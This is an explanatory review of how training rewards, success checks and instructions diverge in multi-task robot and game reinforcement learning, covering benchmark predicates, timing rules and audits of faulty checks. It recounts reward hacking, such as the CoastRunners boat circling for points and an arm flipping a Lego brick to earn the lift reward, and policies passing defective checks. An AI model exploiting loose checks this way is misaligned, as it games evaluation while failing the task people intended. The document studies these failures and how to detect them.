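# Reward Misspecification and Mismatched Success Criteria in Multi-Task Embodied Reinforcement Learning

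## Intention, instruction, success check and training reward

Multi-task embodied reinforcement learning uses reward to train a single policy on many tasks that a body carries out in a physical scene. The policy is the learned rule the agent uses to choose actions based on its observations and a description of the task. The body is usually a robot arm, and it often exists only in a simulator. The simulator is a program that tracks the position of every object, computes what happens when the arm pushes one of them, and renders the scene as the arm's cameras would show it. Simulated practice takes few resources and breaks nothing, so an agent can practice for millions of steps.

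The scenes vary a good deal. *Meta-World* (Yu, Quillen and colleagues, 2019) has 50 tasks for a simulated arm at a table, such as opening a drawer or pressing a button. *LIBERO* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) has 130 household tasks with bowls, cabinets and a stove. Game worlds also count as embodied settings, since a boat on a race course is a body moving through a scene, and the game's score can serve as the reward.

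Reinforcement learning divides time into steps. At step $t$ the simulator is in a state $s_t$, which fixes where everything is. The agent takes an action $a_t$, such as a small movement of the gripper. The simulator then computes the next state and returns a number, the reward $r_t$. An episode is one attempt at the task, from a starting state to a time limit or an earlier stop, and its record of states, actions and rewards is a trajectory, $\tau$. Training adjusts the policy $\pi$ to raise the expected discounted return,

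$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T}\gamma^{t}r_t\right]$$

where the discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less.

With many tasks, the policy also receives a description $z_i$ of the current task $i$, and the objective becomes an average over the distribution $p$ from which training draws its tasks. McLean, Chatzaroulas and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-World+*, a reworked release of the 50-task benchmark, define it in essentially this form:

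$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{i\sim p}\left[\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi(\cdot\mid s,z_i)}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T}\gamma^{t}r_t^{i}\right]\right]$$

The task description can be a code, such as the one-hot vector used in Meta-World, or an English sentence. Each task has its own reward function $r^i$, and the designer's intention enters the formula only through these functions. Because the formula averages over tasks, a policy can score well on it and still fail some tasks completely.

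*RLinf-VLA* (Zang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) used reinforcement learning to train a vision-language-action model (VLA) on all 130 LIBERO tasks at once. A VLA is a neural policy that turns camera images and an instruction directly into robot actions. Training raised the model's average success rate from 42.09% to 98.11%. A few lines of code for each task determine whether an attempt counts as a success, so how meaningful this figure is depends on how well that code matches what somebody wanted the robot to do.

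### Four descriptions of one task

The designer's intention is what a person wants to happen in the scene. Much of it goes unsaid. For example, someone who wants a drawer open also wants the cup beside it to stay upright. The instruction is the task description the agent receives, in words or as a code. The success check is the rule that labels an episode a success or a failure. It is usually code that reads the simulator's state. The training reward is the number the agent receives at each step or at the end of the episode, and training maximises it.

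LIBERO's task files pair each instruction with a success check. One instruction reads "open the top drawer of the cabinet and put the bowl in it". Its check combines two predicates, statements that are true or false of a given state: the top drawer is open, and the bowl is in the top drawer. The episode ends once both are true. Liu and colleagues wrote these checks to match the instructions, but the instruction doesn't specify how many centimetres count as open, so whoever writes the predicate has to decide. The scene also contains a plate, which neither the instruction nor the check mentions.

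The agent receives the instruction and its observations, but not the intention, the success check or the training reward. In Zang and colleagues' set-up, the observations are camera images and the state of the robot's joints. The success check reads the drawer's exact position from the simulator, while the policy has to work from pixels. Training changes the policy by making actions that led to more reward more likely. The number that a paper reports usually comes from the success check. The intention affects the result only through how well the designer wrote the instruction, the success check and the training reward.

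It may seem wasteful to write a reward and a check separately. Yu and colleagues did so because the value of a reward is "not directly indicative" of how successful a policy is. Their rewards run from 0 to 10 at each step and combine payments for reaching, grasping and placing, so a middling total could mean several things. Their check typically asks one question, whether the object lies close enough to its goal:

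$$\lVert o-g\rVert_2<\epsilon$$

Here $o$ is the object's position, $g$ the goal position and $\epsilon$ a threshold such as 5 cm.

The success check could serve as the reward by itself. This reward would be sparse, because the agent would receive it only when the check passes. A dense reward gives the agent credit at every step for apparent progress towards the goal. Popov, Heess and colleagues (2017), in *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation*, compared the two on a simulated arm that had to pick up one Lego brick and stack it on another within 7.5 seconds. With the sparse reward alone, the arm never learned the full task, because random movement almost never stacks two bricks and so almost never produces a reward. The arm did learn to stack when it received 0.125 for bringing the fingers to the brick, 0.25 for lifting it at least 3 cm and 1.0 for stacking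 it, with smooth increases in between as the hand neared the brick and the brick neared its place.

Large pretrained policies have changed this trade-off. A model that already succeeds in four attempts out of ten finds a sparse reward often enough to learn from it, and several recent systems use no other reward. Wan, Yue and colleagues (2026) point out in *No Free Checker*, a survey of about 150 ways of judging robot behaviour, that the same binary success signal then scores the benchmark and supplies the reward, and in some pipelines also filters the training data. This removes any gap between reward and check, but it also means that an error in the check both trains the policy and inflates the reported success rate, with no second measurement to reveal it. The survey adds that papers report the check's error rate far less often than the success rate it produces.

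A real robot has no simulator state to read. Instead of a hand-written reward, researchers can use a reward model, which is a trained network that scores an episode from images and the instruction.

### Opening the middle drawer

An invented example shows how the four come apart. A cabinet has three drawers, one above another, each with 20 cm of travel, and a cup stands in front of it. The designer wants the middle drawer open wide enough to reach into, and everything else left alone. The instruction is "open the middle drawer". (LIBERO contains a task in almost the same words, as the list of instructions in *Dynamic Mixture of Progressive Parameter-Efficient Expert Library for Lifelong Robot Learning* (2025) shows.) The success check passes if the middle drawer stands at least 15 cm out at any step. The training reward is dense, and each step pays

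$$r_t=0.25\,h_t+0.75\,\min\left(\frac{d_t}{15},\,1\right)$$

where $d_t$ is the extension of the middle drawer in centimetres and $h_t$ is 1 while the gripper holds a drawer handle and 0 otherwise. The designer copied the handle term from a cabinet with only one drawer, so any handle counts.

The table gives four ways an episode might end, with the gripper still on the handle each time.

| Outcome | Intention | Instruction | Success check | Training reward per step |
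|---|---|---|---|---|
| Middle drawer fully open (20 cm) | Met | Fulfilled | Success | 1.00 |
| Middle drawer open 14 cm, just short of the threshold | Met, since a hand fits in | Fulfilled, since the words set no distance | Failure | 0.95 |
| Upper drawer open instead | Not met | Not fulfilled | Failure | 0.25 |
| Middle drawer fully open, cup knocked over | Not met | Fulfilled | Success | 1.00 |

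The 14 cm episode is a silent failure because the check rejects it even though it fulfilled the instruction. *Phantom Success, Silent Failure* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduced this term, along with "phantom success" for an episode that the check accepts even though it did not fulfil the instruction. An episode with this cabinet would be a phantom success if the robot yanked the drawer out to 15 cm and it slid shut again, because the check only tests whether the drawer reached 15 cm at some step.

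The upper drawer is a distractor object, meaning one in the scene that the instruction does not ask the agent to act on. Opening it is a wrong-object failure, in which the agent performs the requested action on a distractor object and the requested task fails. The success check correctly counts this as a failure, but the reward is still 0.25 higher than for standing idle. While every drawer is shut, the reward is also the same for all three handles. An agent that explores enough will discover that only the middle handle leads to a reward of 1.00, so the error doesn't change the best policy, but mainly makes it easier for the agent to settle into a bad one. Larger errors of this kind also occur. *CriticHack* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports a drawer experiment in which a reward model scored an episode that opened the upper drawer as highly as one that opened the middle drawer.

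Knocking over the cup is a side behaviour, meaning anything the agent does or changes that the task does not require, whether or not it is harmful. The episode isn't a phantom success, because the drawer is open and the instruction does not involve the cup. The cup affects neither the success check nor the reward.

That indifference can become a preference for the careless path if the dense reward is replaced with a sparse one that gives a reward of 1 at the moment the check passes. With $\gamma=0.99$, a careful path around the cup that takes 50 steps has a return of $0.99^{50}\approx0.61$, while a straight path through it that takes 40 steps has a return of $0.99^{40}\approx0.67$. Training then favours knocking over the cup, by about a tenth, although nobody wrote a reward for doing so.

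This reward is therefore misspecified. A training reward is misspecified when it highly rewards some behaviour that is not what the designer wants. Misspecification is a property of the reward, and it can be harmless as long as no policy finds that behaviour. Reward hacking is behaviour that raises the training reward while the intended outcome fails to improve or gets worse.

### Two early cases

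OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes the best-known example, an agent that learned to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game in which the score comes from hitting targets along the course. The designers wanted the agent to finish the race, but it found a lagoon where it could circle and knock over the same three targets each time they reappeared. Although it repeatedly caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way round the track, it scored on average 20% higher than human players.

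OpenAI had included the game in an internal benchmark of racing ability, assuming that the score would reflect finishing the race. The score was therefore both the training reward and the reported result, and it looked excellent. Code that tested whether the boat had crossed the finish line would have exposed the problem at once.

In the other case, the Lego experiment, Popov and colleagues were designing their staged rewards when they saw the arm flip the brick over and receive the reward for grasping it. They had assumed that a brick could be 3 cm above the table only if the arm was holding it, but the code measured the height at the wrong point on the brick. According to Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *Specification gaming*, that point was the bottom face, which rises when the brick is turned upside down, even without lifting. With another version of the reward, the arm grasped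 the brick but did not stack it, because the grasping reward stopped before the stacking reward began.

Unlike the boat's circling, flipping the brick earns only the intermediate reward. A count of stacked bricks would have stayed at zero, making the mismatch between the reward and the success check visible. Krakovna and colleagues attribute such behaviour to the task specification rather than to any flaw in the learning algorithm. This seems right in both cases, since the boat and the arm each found a good way to earn reward.

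### Why many tasks are harder than one

Popov and colleagues had one task, and they could watch the arm and repair the reward. Few people will do that for 130 tasks, so designers work from templates. McLean and colleagues recount that the designers of Meta-World's first set of rewards wrote one for picking up and placing an object, then modified it for every other task. For plain reaching, they cut the parts about gripping and carrying. LIBERO's instructions also come from sentence templates. Templates save labour, and a common structure across rewards helps one policy learn all the tasks. But a mistake in a template can spread to every task built from it, and a correct template can be adapted wrongly, as the handle term was in the invented cabinet example. Such mistakes are common enough that Song and colleagues found 61 defects in success checks when they audited 142 tasks.

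The tasks also share one policy. In LIBERO's Goal suite, ten tasks use the same objects in the same places, so the agent needs the instruction to determine whether to open the middle drawer or turn on the stove. If the reward function for one task gives a small reward for handling the wrong drawer, training on it updates the same network that must open the other drawer on request, and the policy may distinguish the two tasks less reliably. Sharing a policy is hard even with sound rewards. The best algorithm that Yu and colleagues tested averaged 68.3% success on ten tasks and 38.5% on fifty.

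The usual headline figure is a mean over tasks, which can hide failure on individual tasks. Zang and colleagues report success rates by suite, with 98.12% on their 90-task suite. A policy that never completed one task and succeeded 99.2% of the time on the other 89 would produce the same figure. Yu and colleagues also chart every task separately, which takes a page but shows where a policy fails, though each bar still relies on that task's own success check. Song and colleagues found that X-VLA, a VLA, had a 95% success rate on a task called "click bell", but in many of those episodes the gripper had stopped above the bell without touching it. Under a repaired check the rate fell to 20%, while the model's average over the whole benchmark, with the other checks also repaired, dropped by only 3.4 points.

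## How a simulator decides that a task has succeeded

A success check is a short program, and whoever writes it has to settle questions that the instruction leaves open. Song and colleagues split the program into three steps: measuring something in the scene, testing a condition on that measurement, and deciding when the result becomes final. Some benchmarks also require the agent to announce that it has finished, and some fail an episode early if the agent does the wrong thing. Any of these choices can change whether the same behaviour counts as a success.

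### What the check measures

A physics simulator stores positions, orientations, hinge angles and contact forces, and a success check can use any of these. Most checks in Meta-World use the distance from an object to its goal, even when the task isn't about distance. To open a faucet, for example, the arm has to rotate a handle, but the check passes when the faucet's tracked point is within 7 cm of a target point. How much rotation this takes depends on the handle's length. With a 15 cm handle (an invented figure), the check would pass about 27 degrees short of the target, because 2 × 15 × sin(13.5°) ≈ 7. A check on the joint angle would make that tolerance explicit.

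A few of the 50 tasks use other quantities. Yu and colleagues count hammering as done when the nail has travelled more than 9 cm into the block, and lifting a nut off a peg as done when the nut has risen more than 15 cm. Distance doesn't measure which way an object faces. In *Chunking the Critic*, a 2025 paper on training methods, an arm pushes a box to a target position and orientation, and succeeds if the box ends up within 5 cm and 0.5 radians (about 29 degrees) of the target.

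Positions don't show whether the robot has let go of an object. As a shortcut, RoboTwin 2.0, a benchmark of two-armed tasks, uses the last command sent to the gripper. Its check for "place object stand" passes if the robot has told both grippers to open and the horizontal distance between object and stand is under 3 cm. Song and colleagues made a simulated robot carry a computer mouse over the stand, lift it and send the open command. The check passed on the next physics step, with the mouse still in the gripper 21 cm above the stand. Their repaired check uses contact force instead and counts an object as held for as long as the gripper's links press on it.

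### Thresholds and goal formulas

The simplest condition is a threshold. Meta-World's thresholds range from 2 cm for pressing the button on a coffee machine to 12 cm for pushing an object with a stick, which also requires the robot to be holding the stick. The handle must come within 5 cm of its goal in the "handle pull" task but only within 8 cm in "handle pull side", although the two tasks look much alike. McLean and colleagues kept the earlier task definitions in their 2025 release so that researchers could reproduce old results.

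Household tasks usually need several conditions at once. LIBERO's task files join them with "And", in a template that *LIBERO-RECOVER* (2026), a test of how well robots recover from failures, reproduces. The goal for the drawer and the bowl amounts to

$$\text{Open}(\text{top drawer})\wedge\text{In}(\text{bowl},\text{top drawer})$$

The English instruction sits in a separate field, and nothing in the template forces the two to agree.

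These files are written in BDDL, a language introduced by *BEHAVIOR* (2021), a benchmark of 100 household activities. Its predicates cover temperature and wetness as well as position, so a goal can require food to be cooked. A BDDL goal describes a set of acceptable end states. *Embodied Agent Interface* (2024), a benchmark for language models that plan such activities, gives the example of pairing apples with jars. With two apples and two jars, either pairing satisfies the goal. A check that required a particular apple in each jar would reject one of these pairings, although the person asking presumably doesn't care which apple goes where.

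A person still has to define when a chore is finished. For *BEHAVIOR-1K* (2024), which extends the benchmark to 1,000 activities, lay annotators used a visual editor to write one goal definition for each activity. The 2021 benchmark allowed any number of definitions per activity because people differ about what an activity involves.

DeepMind's XLand generates goals automatically. Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues (2021), in *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents*, describe it as a space of 3D worlds with ramps and floors at different heights, coloured cubes, spheres, pyramids and slabs, and up to three players. The basic relations are being near, on, seeing and holding, together with their negations, and they apply to objects, players and floors. A goal consists of one or more options, and each option is a set of relations that must all hold at once. One of their examples has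 the form

$$g=(\phi_1\wedge\phi_2)\vee(\phi_2\wedge\phi_3\wedge\phi_4)$$

where $\phi_1$ means that the player holds a purple sphere, $\phi_2$ that the player is near a yellow sphere, $\phi_3$ that the player sees an opponent, and $\phi_4$ that the opponent isn't holding the yellow sphere. If $\phi_{ij}$ is the $j$-th relation in option $i$, with value 1 when true and 0 when false, the reward in state $s$ is

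$$r_g(s)=\max_i\,\min_j\,\phi_{ij}(s)$$

The minimum over an option's relations is 1 only if all of them hold, and the maximum over the options is 1 if at least one option is complete. A player who stands near the yellow sphere while holding the purple one therefore gets the reward whatever the opponent is doing.

Any combination of the relations using "and", "or" and "not" can be written in this form, so Stooke and colleagues can generate an enormous number of tasks without programming further checks. But every relation depends only on the current state. A goal such as "pick up the sphere and then put it back" cannot be expressed directly, because the final state may look exactly like the first one.

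### When the condition must hold

Suppose a robot arm has to push a puck to within 5 cm of a mark, and the simulator measures the distance every half second. The puck slides over the mark, the arm brings it back, and a gripper finger snags it as the arm withdraws.

| Time (s) | 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 2.5 | 3.0 | 3.5 | 4.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance (cm) | 20 | 11 | 4 | 9 | 6 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 7 |

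The verdict depends on the timing rule and on the time limit.

| Time limit | Within 5 cm at any step | Within 5 cm at the last step | Within 5 cm for one second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 s | Success | Failure | Failure |
| 3.0 s | Success | Success | Failure |
| 4.0 s | Success | Failure | Success |

Researchers have scored Meta-World under two of these rules. *Exploration in Approximate Hyper-State Space for Meta Reinforcement Learning* (2020) counts success at any moment in the episode and attributes this rule to the protocol of Yu and colleagues. *Benchmarking Massively Parallelized Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning for Robotics Tasks* (2025) also counts success at any moment, but notes that this is less restrictive than checking only the end of the episode. *Chunking the Critic* counts only the final step, to come closer to real use. Two success rates on the same Meta-World task can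 therefore measure different things. A policy that reaches the goal and then overshoots it would score well under the any-moment rule and badly under the final-step rule.

The training reward can follow a third rule. In the 2020 paper, the agent receives 1 when the success flag is true and 0 when it is false. If the episode continues after the first success, this rewards the agent for staying at the goal, which the reported success rate doesn't require. In XLand, episodes always last 900 steps, about two minutes of play, and the agent receives 1 for every step on which its goal holds. Ignoring discounting, an agent that stays in the goal state for 600 steps receives 600, compared with 5 for an agent that passes through it for five steps.

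The three robot benchmarks that Song and colleagues audited end the episode at the first state that passes. This is the "any step" rule, except that the rest of the motion never happens. In the puck example, the episode would stop at 1.0 s, with the puck still sliding. Stopping there also makes a "last step" rule pointless, since the last step is then the one that passed. Song and colleagues found a check that accepted a stack of three blocks while it was toppling, and their repaired checks require the conditions to hold for one second.

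No timing rule suits every task. If success is checked only at the last step, a robot that taps a bell and then withdraws is marked as failing, even though it did the task, because its gripper is no longer near the bell. The one-second rule counts the attempt in the bottom row of the table as a success, even though the puck ends up off target.

### Stop actions

In object navigation, an agent must find an object, such as a chair, in an unfamiliar building. An agent that wanders through enough rooms will eventually pass a chair, so a check on position alone would count an accidental encounter as a success. *ObjectNav Revisited* (2020), a set of recommendations for evaluating such agents, therefore requires the agent to take a stop action to signal that it has found the object.

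*Instance-Specific Image Goal Navigation* (2022) lists the full set of conditions for success. The agent must issue the stop action, be in a position its body could occupy, be within a set distance of the object, and be able to see the object from there by looking around. The Habitat Challenge, a navigation competition, set the distance at 1 metre and limited the agent to 500 steps. *Stubborn* (2022) notes that these rules didn't require the agent to face the object.

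When a task includes a stop action, the agent must judge for itself when it has finished. It fails if it stops too early or if it stands beside the target until time runs out. *Learning to Terminate in Object Navigation* (2023) gives this decision its own network, separate from the one that moves the agent. Two episodes in *HarnessVLN* (2026), a navigation system that checks its own stops against a depth camera, show how hard the decision can be. In one, the agent's stored estimate put a picture 0.40 m away, but the camera measured 4.65 m. The system blocked the stop, and the agent later succeeded. In the other, the camera measured 1.20 m and the system approved the stop, but the agent was outside the benchmark's success region.

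Recent work still requires the agent to issue a stop action, but the other conditions for success vary. *HiRO-Nav* (2026) requires the target to be in view as well as close. *Embodied Agents Take Control* (2026), which tests general-purpose models as navigators, accepts a stop within 1 metre of an annotated viewpoint, while the original evaluator allowed only 0.1 metres. It repeats other groups' published results unchanged, so it may be comparing its own scores with scores computed under the stricter rule.

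The same paper reports a second score that also credits stops farther from the target if the target appeared in one of the last three images. Claude Opus 5.5 screened 953 stops for this score and judged the target visible in 699, or 73%, so many of these agents had apparently found the target without getting close enough. The paper treats the second score as a supplement because an agent can see a chair across the room without reaching it.

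### Failed, or not done yet

In most manipulation benchmarks, no single mistake ends the episode. *E0.5* (2026), a robot model, follows the usual procedure for LIBERO. The policy has 400 steps in three of the suites and 700 in the Long suite, and an episode fails only when these run out. A robot that drops a bottle, picks it up and then completes the task gets the same score as one that makes no mistakes. The model succeeds in 98.2% to 99.4% of episodes, depending on the suite, but these figures don't show how many of the successes involved a fumble.

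An episode in such a benchmark fails if the task isn't done in time, so the time limit is part of the success check. With a tighter limit, the benchmark would measure speed and efficiency as well as ability. A looser limit gives the agent more chances to succeed by accident, especially under the "any step" rule.

### Three kinds of evaluation in SIMA

SIMA is a Google DeepMind project that trains agents to follow instructions in 3D games using only the screen, keyboard and mouse, as a human player does. In *Scaling Instructable Agents Across Many Simulated Worlds*, Abi Raad, Ahuja and colleagues (2024) trained the first agent to imitate human players. In *SIMA 2*, the SIMA Team (2025) added reinforcement learning on tasks that each combine a saved game state, an instruction and a verification function. SIMA's checks are a useful comparison with those in the robot benchmarks because most commercial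 games don't reveal their internal state.

Both versions use three kinds of evaluation. In research environments, code reads the simulator's state directly, for example to test whether the agent has lifted a cube. In many tasks, touching a distractor object fails the episode at once, even if the agent might still have completed the task.

In commercial games, programs can detect success by reading the screen. For example, No Man's Sky, a space exploration game, displays text when a player collects carbon, which a text-recognition program can detect. SIMA 2 uses such programs in eight games, and some of the programs also check pixel colours or the agent's keyboard and mouse inputs. This method is fast and needs no human judgement, but it works only for events that the programs can recognise from the screen or the inputs. It can't cover a task like "make a pile of rocks to mark this spot",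 because no game displays a message when that happens.

Human raters judge the remaining tasks from video. For the first SIMA, the raters had played the game for at least 16 hours, and typically five rated each video. Abi Raad and colleagues told them to fail an episode if the agent did something irrelevant first, even if it then completed the task. Without this rule, an agent could get credit for opening every menu in turn until it hit the right one.

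The judges' rule also caused some human players to fail. On a set of No Man's Sky tasks, experienced human players succeeded 60% of the time, the SIMA agent 34%, and an agent trained without access to the instructions 11%. The judges weren't told that some of the videos showed humans. Some players failed because they opened the starship menu before recharging the mining beam, or switched to analysis mode before mining oxygen. Going by the instruction alone, these look like silent failures, but they are an intended result of the rule. So 60% shouldn't be taken as the limit of what a skilled player can do in the game. Abi Raad and colleagues add that 100% may be out of reach for anyone, since judges disagree about ambiguous tasks.

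Plausible behaviour passes 11% of the time without any knowledge of the task. The agent scored 23 points higher than this, a little under half of the 49-point gap between guessing and human play.

### What SIMA 2 changed

The SIMA Team made the automatic checks harder to pass in three ways. Checks that look for text on the screen now often require it to stay for several seconds, which favours an agent that stops because it has finished over one that is only passing through. In a subset of tasks, the agent may perform only a limited number of actions after completing the task. The suite also has many more chains of instructions, in which the agent succeeds only if it completes every step. An agent that completes each of three steps 80% of the time, independently, would complete the chain only 51% of the time.

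The older agent scores lower on this suite than on the original one, which the SIMA Team attributes to the changes as a whole. The requirement to stay still is one of several causes, and its share of the difference is unknown. That requirement is reasonable for an agent that will soon get another instruction, but it isn't part of the instruction "gather wood".

The SIMA Team included moments with no action in SIMA 2's training examples so that the agent would stay still after finishing a task. SIMA 2 roughly doubles SIMA 1's success rate on the new suite. Some of that lead may come from this habit, which the new checks test for, but SIMA 2 has a similar lead under human evaluation, which suggests that most of the lead comes from something else.

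Time limits affected the human scores here too. Some tasks allowed as little as three seconds, and people often ran out of time because they started slowly, the connection lagged or the controls were fiddly. The SIMA Team therefore reports human results with and without the limits. It also warns against reading too much into the comparison between humans and agents, since people tended to fail by running out of time and agents by exploring badly.

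### Partial credit

The checks described so far return only pass or fail. This is a poor measure for long tasks, where every policy may fail and one that did nearly everything scores the same as one that never moved. The BEHAVIOR Challenge, a competition on long household tasks, gives partial credit equal to the fraction of goal conditions satisfied. *Scaling Online Exploration for Robot Agents* (2026) reports this score on six tasks where earlier entries had made little progress.

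The fraction of goal conditions met depends on how the goal is written. If a goal has five easy conditions and a hard one, a policy that never meets the hard one can still average 83%. The scoring rule must also specify whether a condition that already held at the start counts. An average of 50% could mean that half the episodes succeeded completely and the rest met no conditions, or that every episode met half its conditions.

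Other benchmarks give credit only for steps completed in order. Wan and colleagues describe CALVIN, which gives the robot a chain of five instructions and counts how many it completes before its first failure. A policy therefore cannot earn credit by meeting scattered easy conditions, but one that always fails the first instruction scores zero even if it could have done the other four.

Navigation benchmarks grade the successes instead. Their usual measure multiplies each success by the ratio of the shortest path to the path the agent took:

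$$\text{SPL}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}S_i\,\frac{l_i}{\max(p_i,\,l_i)}$$

Here $N$ is the number of episodes, $S_i$ is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, and $l_i$ and $p_i$ are the lengths of the shortest path and the agent's path. An agent that walks 20 metres to a chair when the shortest path is 10 metres scores 0.5. SIMA's judges would give no credit to an agent that took the wrong kind of detour.

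A graded score can also be converted back to pass or fail. When SIMA 2 practises on its own, Google's Gemini model rates a video of each episode from 0 to 100 for completing the task and avoiding unnecessary actions, and a score of 50 or more counts as a success. If an agent's scores all rise from 55 to 75, its success rate stays at 100%.

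## Where success checks and instructions disagree

Benchmark designers usually test a success check on demonstrations. RoboTwin 2.0, for example, keeps a starting layout for evaluation only if a scripted expert, a hand-written program that performs the task, passes the check from that layout. This shows that the check accepts one correct way of doing the task. Learned policies also stop halfway or find other ways to do the task, and the expert's runs don't test how the check handles those cases.

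### Scripted tasks and human ratings

DeepMind ran into this problem in the Playhouse, a simulated set of furnished rooms where one player gives instructions and another carries them out. *Imitating Interactive Intelligence* (2020) describes six scripted tasks, such as picking up a named object or putting one object near another, which code checked for success. Human players who got no feedback scored well but not perfectly, because their idea of a finished task didn't always match the criteria in the code.

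DeepMind's Interactive Agents Team (2022), in *Evaluating Multimodal Interactive Agents*, measured how well scripted scores predict people's opinion of an agent. In live play, people gave each agent instructions and judged what it did, over about 2,200 five-minute episodes per agent. The team ranked its agents by these ratings and by their scripted scores. The rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and around 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.64. Another method replayed a recorded human interaction up to a chosen moment, let the agent take over, and had people judge a video of the outcome. Its correlation with the live ratings was higher, at 0.81.

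Scripted scores were especially uninformative among the more competent agents. The team attributes the problem partly to the difficulty of writing the checks. For a "lift" task, someone has to decide how high the object must go, and whether a large object must go as high as a small one. But the few scripted tasks also leave out most of what people ask for, so we can't tell from a correlation of 0.64 how many verdicts were wrong. That requires comparing each check with its own instruction.

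### How SimAudit searches for errors

Song and colleagues automated this comparison in November 2026 with a system called SimAudit. They applied it to 142 tasks from RoboTwin 2.0, RoboCasa365 (kitchen tasks), and RoboDojo (which tests policies in simulation and on real robots).

A language model first reads the instruction and the check's source code. It then writes down what must be true of the scene when the task is done, using only the instruction, and what the check accepts, using only the code. Keeping the two descriptions separate makes the code less likely to influence how the model reads the instruction.

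The model then proposes up to four states in which the check's result would differ from a person's judgement, and predicts the check's result for each. For "place object stand", it suggested that the robot might hold the object above the stand, send the open command while its fingers were still closed, set the object down off-centre, or push the stand along with the object.

Next, the model writes a short program to produce each state in the unmodified simulator, using motions the robot could make wherever possible. The original check then runs on that state. If its verdict matches the prediction, the program runs again with cameras pointed at the objects. A second model receives the images, the instruction and the verdict, but not the code, and assesses whether the check was wrong. It rejects states that no robot could bring about, such as an object floating in the air.

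The model proposed 568 states, and the check gave the predicted verdict on 183 of them. About two thirds of these failed the image review. After merging duplicates, Song and colleagues had 61 defects in 49 tasks: 40 phantom successes and 21 silent failures.

Vision-language models are unreliable judges of robot tasks. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best of thirteen models reached a balanced accuracy of only 0.77 on one test. Song and colleagues therefore needed human confirmation, and two annotators independently agreed with all 61 defects. They also found no real defects among 50 rejected candidates.

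The 61 defects are probably genuine, but the search may have missed others. The model made the maximum of four proposals on each of the 142 tasks, 568 in total, so a higher limit might have uncovered more. Raising the limit would also be affordable, since auditing a task costs $0.78 in model use and takes 18 minutes.

### Five causes, two directions

Song and colleagues assign each defect one main cause.

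| Cause | Example | RoboTwin 2.0 | RoboCasa365 | RoboDojo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing condition | "Shake bottle" passes when the robot lifts the bottle 3 cm without shaking it | 10 | 7 | 0 |
| Unstated requirement | "Pick dual bottles" fails unless both bottles are at the centre of the table | 5 | 1 | 9 |
| Proxy signal | A cup stands on its coaster, but the check fails because the last gripper command was 0.7 and "open" means above 0.8 | 15 | 0 | 1 |
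| Loose geometry | A straw lying across the rim of a cup counts as inside it | 0 | 8 | 2 |
| Transient success | A stack of three blocks passes and starts to fall within 60 milliseconds | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Total | | 31 | 18 | 12 |

Missing conditions, loose geometry and transient successes all produced phantom successes, while unstated requirements all produced silent failures. Proxy signals produced ten phantom successes and six silent failures.

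In RoboCasa365, 17 of the 18 defects are phantom successes. Many come from shared functions that decide whether one object is in or on another by testing only contact and horizontal distance, so a piece of fruit beside an overturned colander counts as being in it. Every task that calls one of these functions has the same error. In RoboDojo, by contrast, 9 of the 12 defects are silent failures, mostly because the check demands a particular orientation from an object that looks the same after half a turn. For example, one task rejects a digit 8 if it is upside down. Simulated success rates can therefore be too low as well as too high.

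RoboTwin's success checks produce both false positives and false negatives, and some of these errors are hard to interpret because the episode ends at the first passing state. In ten of the phantom successes, the robot was still holding the object when the episode ended. Song and colleagues let these ten episodes continue with the gripper command still set to open, and every object ended up in the right place. The original record doesn't indicate whether a policy was about to release the object or would have stopped while holding it.

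### Repaired checks and re-scored policies

Song and colleagues repaired the checks by measuring contact force, requiring success to last for one second, adding conditions that the instruction requires, and removing those it doesn't mention. The instructions don't mention the one-second rule, but few people would call a task finished if the result collapses within a second. The repaired checks still accepted 1,233 expert episodes, so the repairs haven't made the tasks harder than their designers intended.

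They then ran published policies and applied both checks to the same episodes. Each policy kept running after it passed the original check, so it could still pass the repaired one later. On RoboTwin's 50 tasks, 3.1% to 5.6% of each policy's verdicts changed, and success rates fell by 2.7 to 3.9 percentage points. Success rates also fell on RoboCasa365, except for two policies whose verdicts did not change, but rose on RoboDojo.

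The largest change was for a policy called VPP on RoboDojo, where 9.1% of verdicts changed (ten of 110 episodes). Those episodes cover only the 11 tasks in which the audit had found a defect, with ten layouts each. The RoboCasa365 results also cover only tasks with a known defect, so the share of changed verdicts would probably be smaller across either full benchmark.

The effect can be much larger on single tasks. X-VLA fell from 95% to 20% on "click bell" because the simulator can report contact across a gap of up to 2 cm. On the same task, LingBot-VA kept all its successes and π0.5 lost all of its own. On "move stapler pad", Evo-1 went from succeeding in no episodes to succeeding in most, because the original check had rejected staplers a few degrees off the required angle.

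Even so, repairing the checks did not change the ranking of the policies on any of the three benchmarks. The errors affect a minority of tasks, often the same ones for every policy, and averaging over all tasks reduces their effect. The repairs might still change which policy someone would choose for a single task, such as ringing a bell.

The number of defects of a given type is also a poor guide to how often policies encounter them. Transient success accounts for only three of the 61 defects, but in the RoboTwin re-scoring, the rule against transient success removed 50 of the 175 phantom successes. Pressing without contact accounted for another 92.

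### An audit in which rankings did change

*Faster and Better?* (Chen, Zhou et al., 2026) starts from a suspicious result. Some methods speed up a VLA by approximating its calculations, without further training. This shouldn't make the policy more capable, yet on some tasks the faster versions scored higher than the original.

They plotted the paths of objects and grippers against the region each check accepts, watched videos where something looked wrong, and then searched for the same mistake in related tasks. Across seven benchmarks, they found 22 bugs and four design limitations. Some bugs are mismatches between the instruction, the demonstrations and the check. In others, the policy receives the wrong instruction or starts in an impossible scene. In one task from LIBERO-PRO, a modified version of LIBERO, the policy was told to turn on the stove, but the check required the stove to be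 off. The remaining bugs introduce random differences, so that two policies with the same random seed face different scenes.

A design limitation is a case where the code works as written but doesn't capture what matters. Some checks don't account for how an object reached its goal, and some results depend heavily on a fixed threshold. The other two limitations concern the simulator, which gives many objects unrealistic masses (a hammer in RoboTwin weighs 1 gram) and smooths the robot's movements more than real hardware does.

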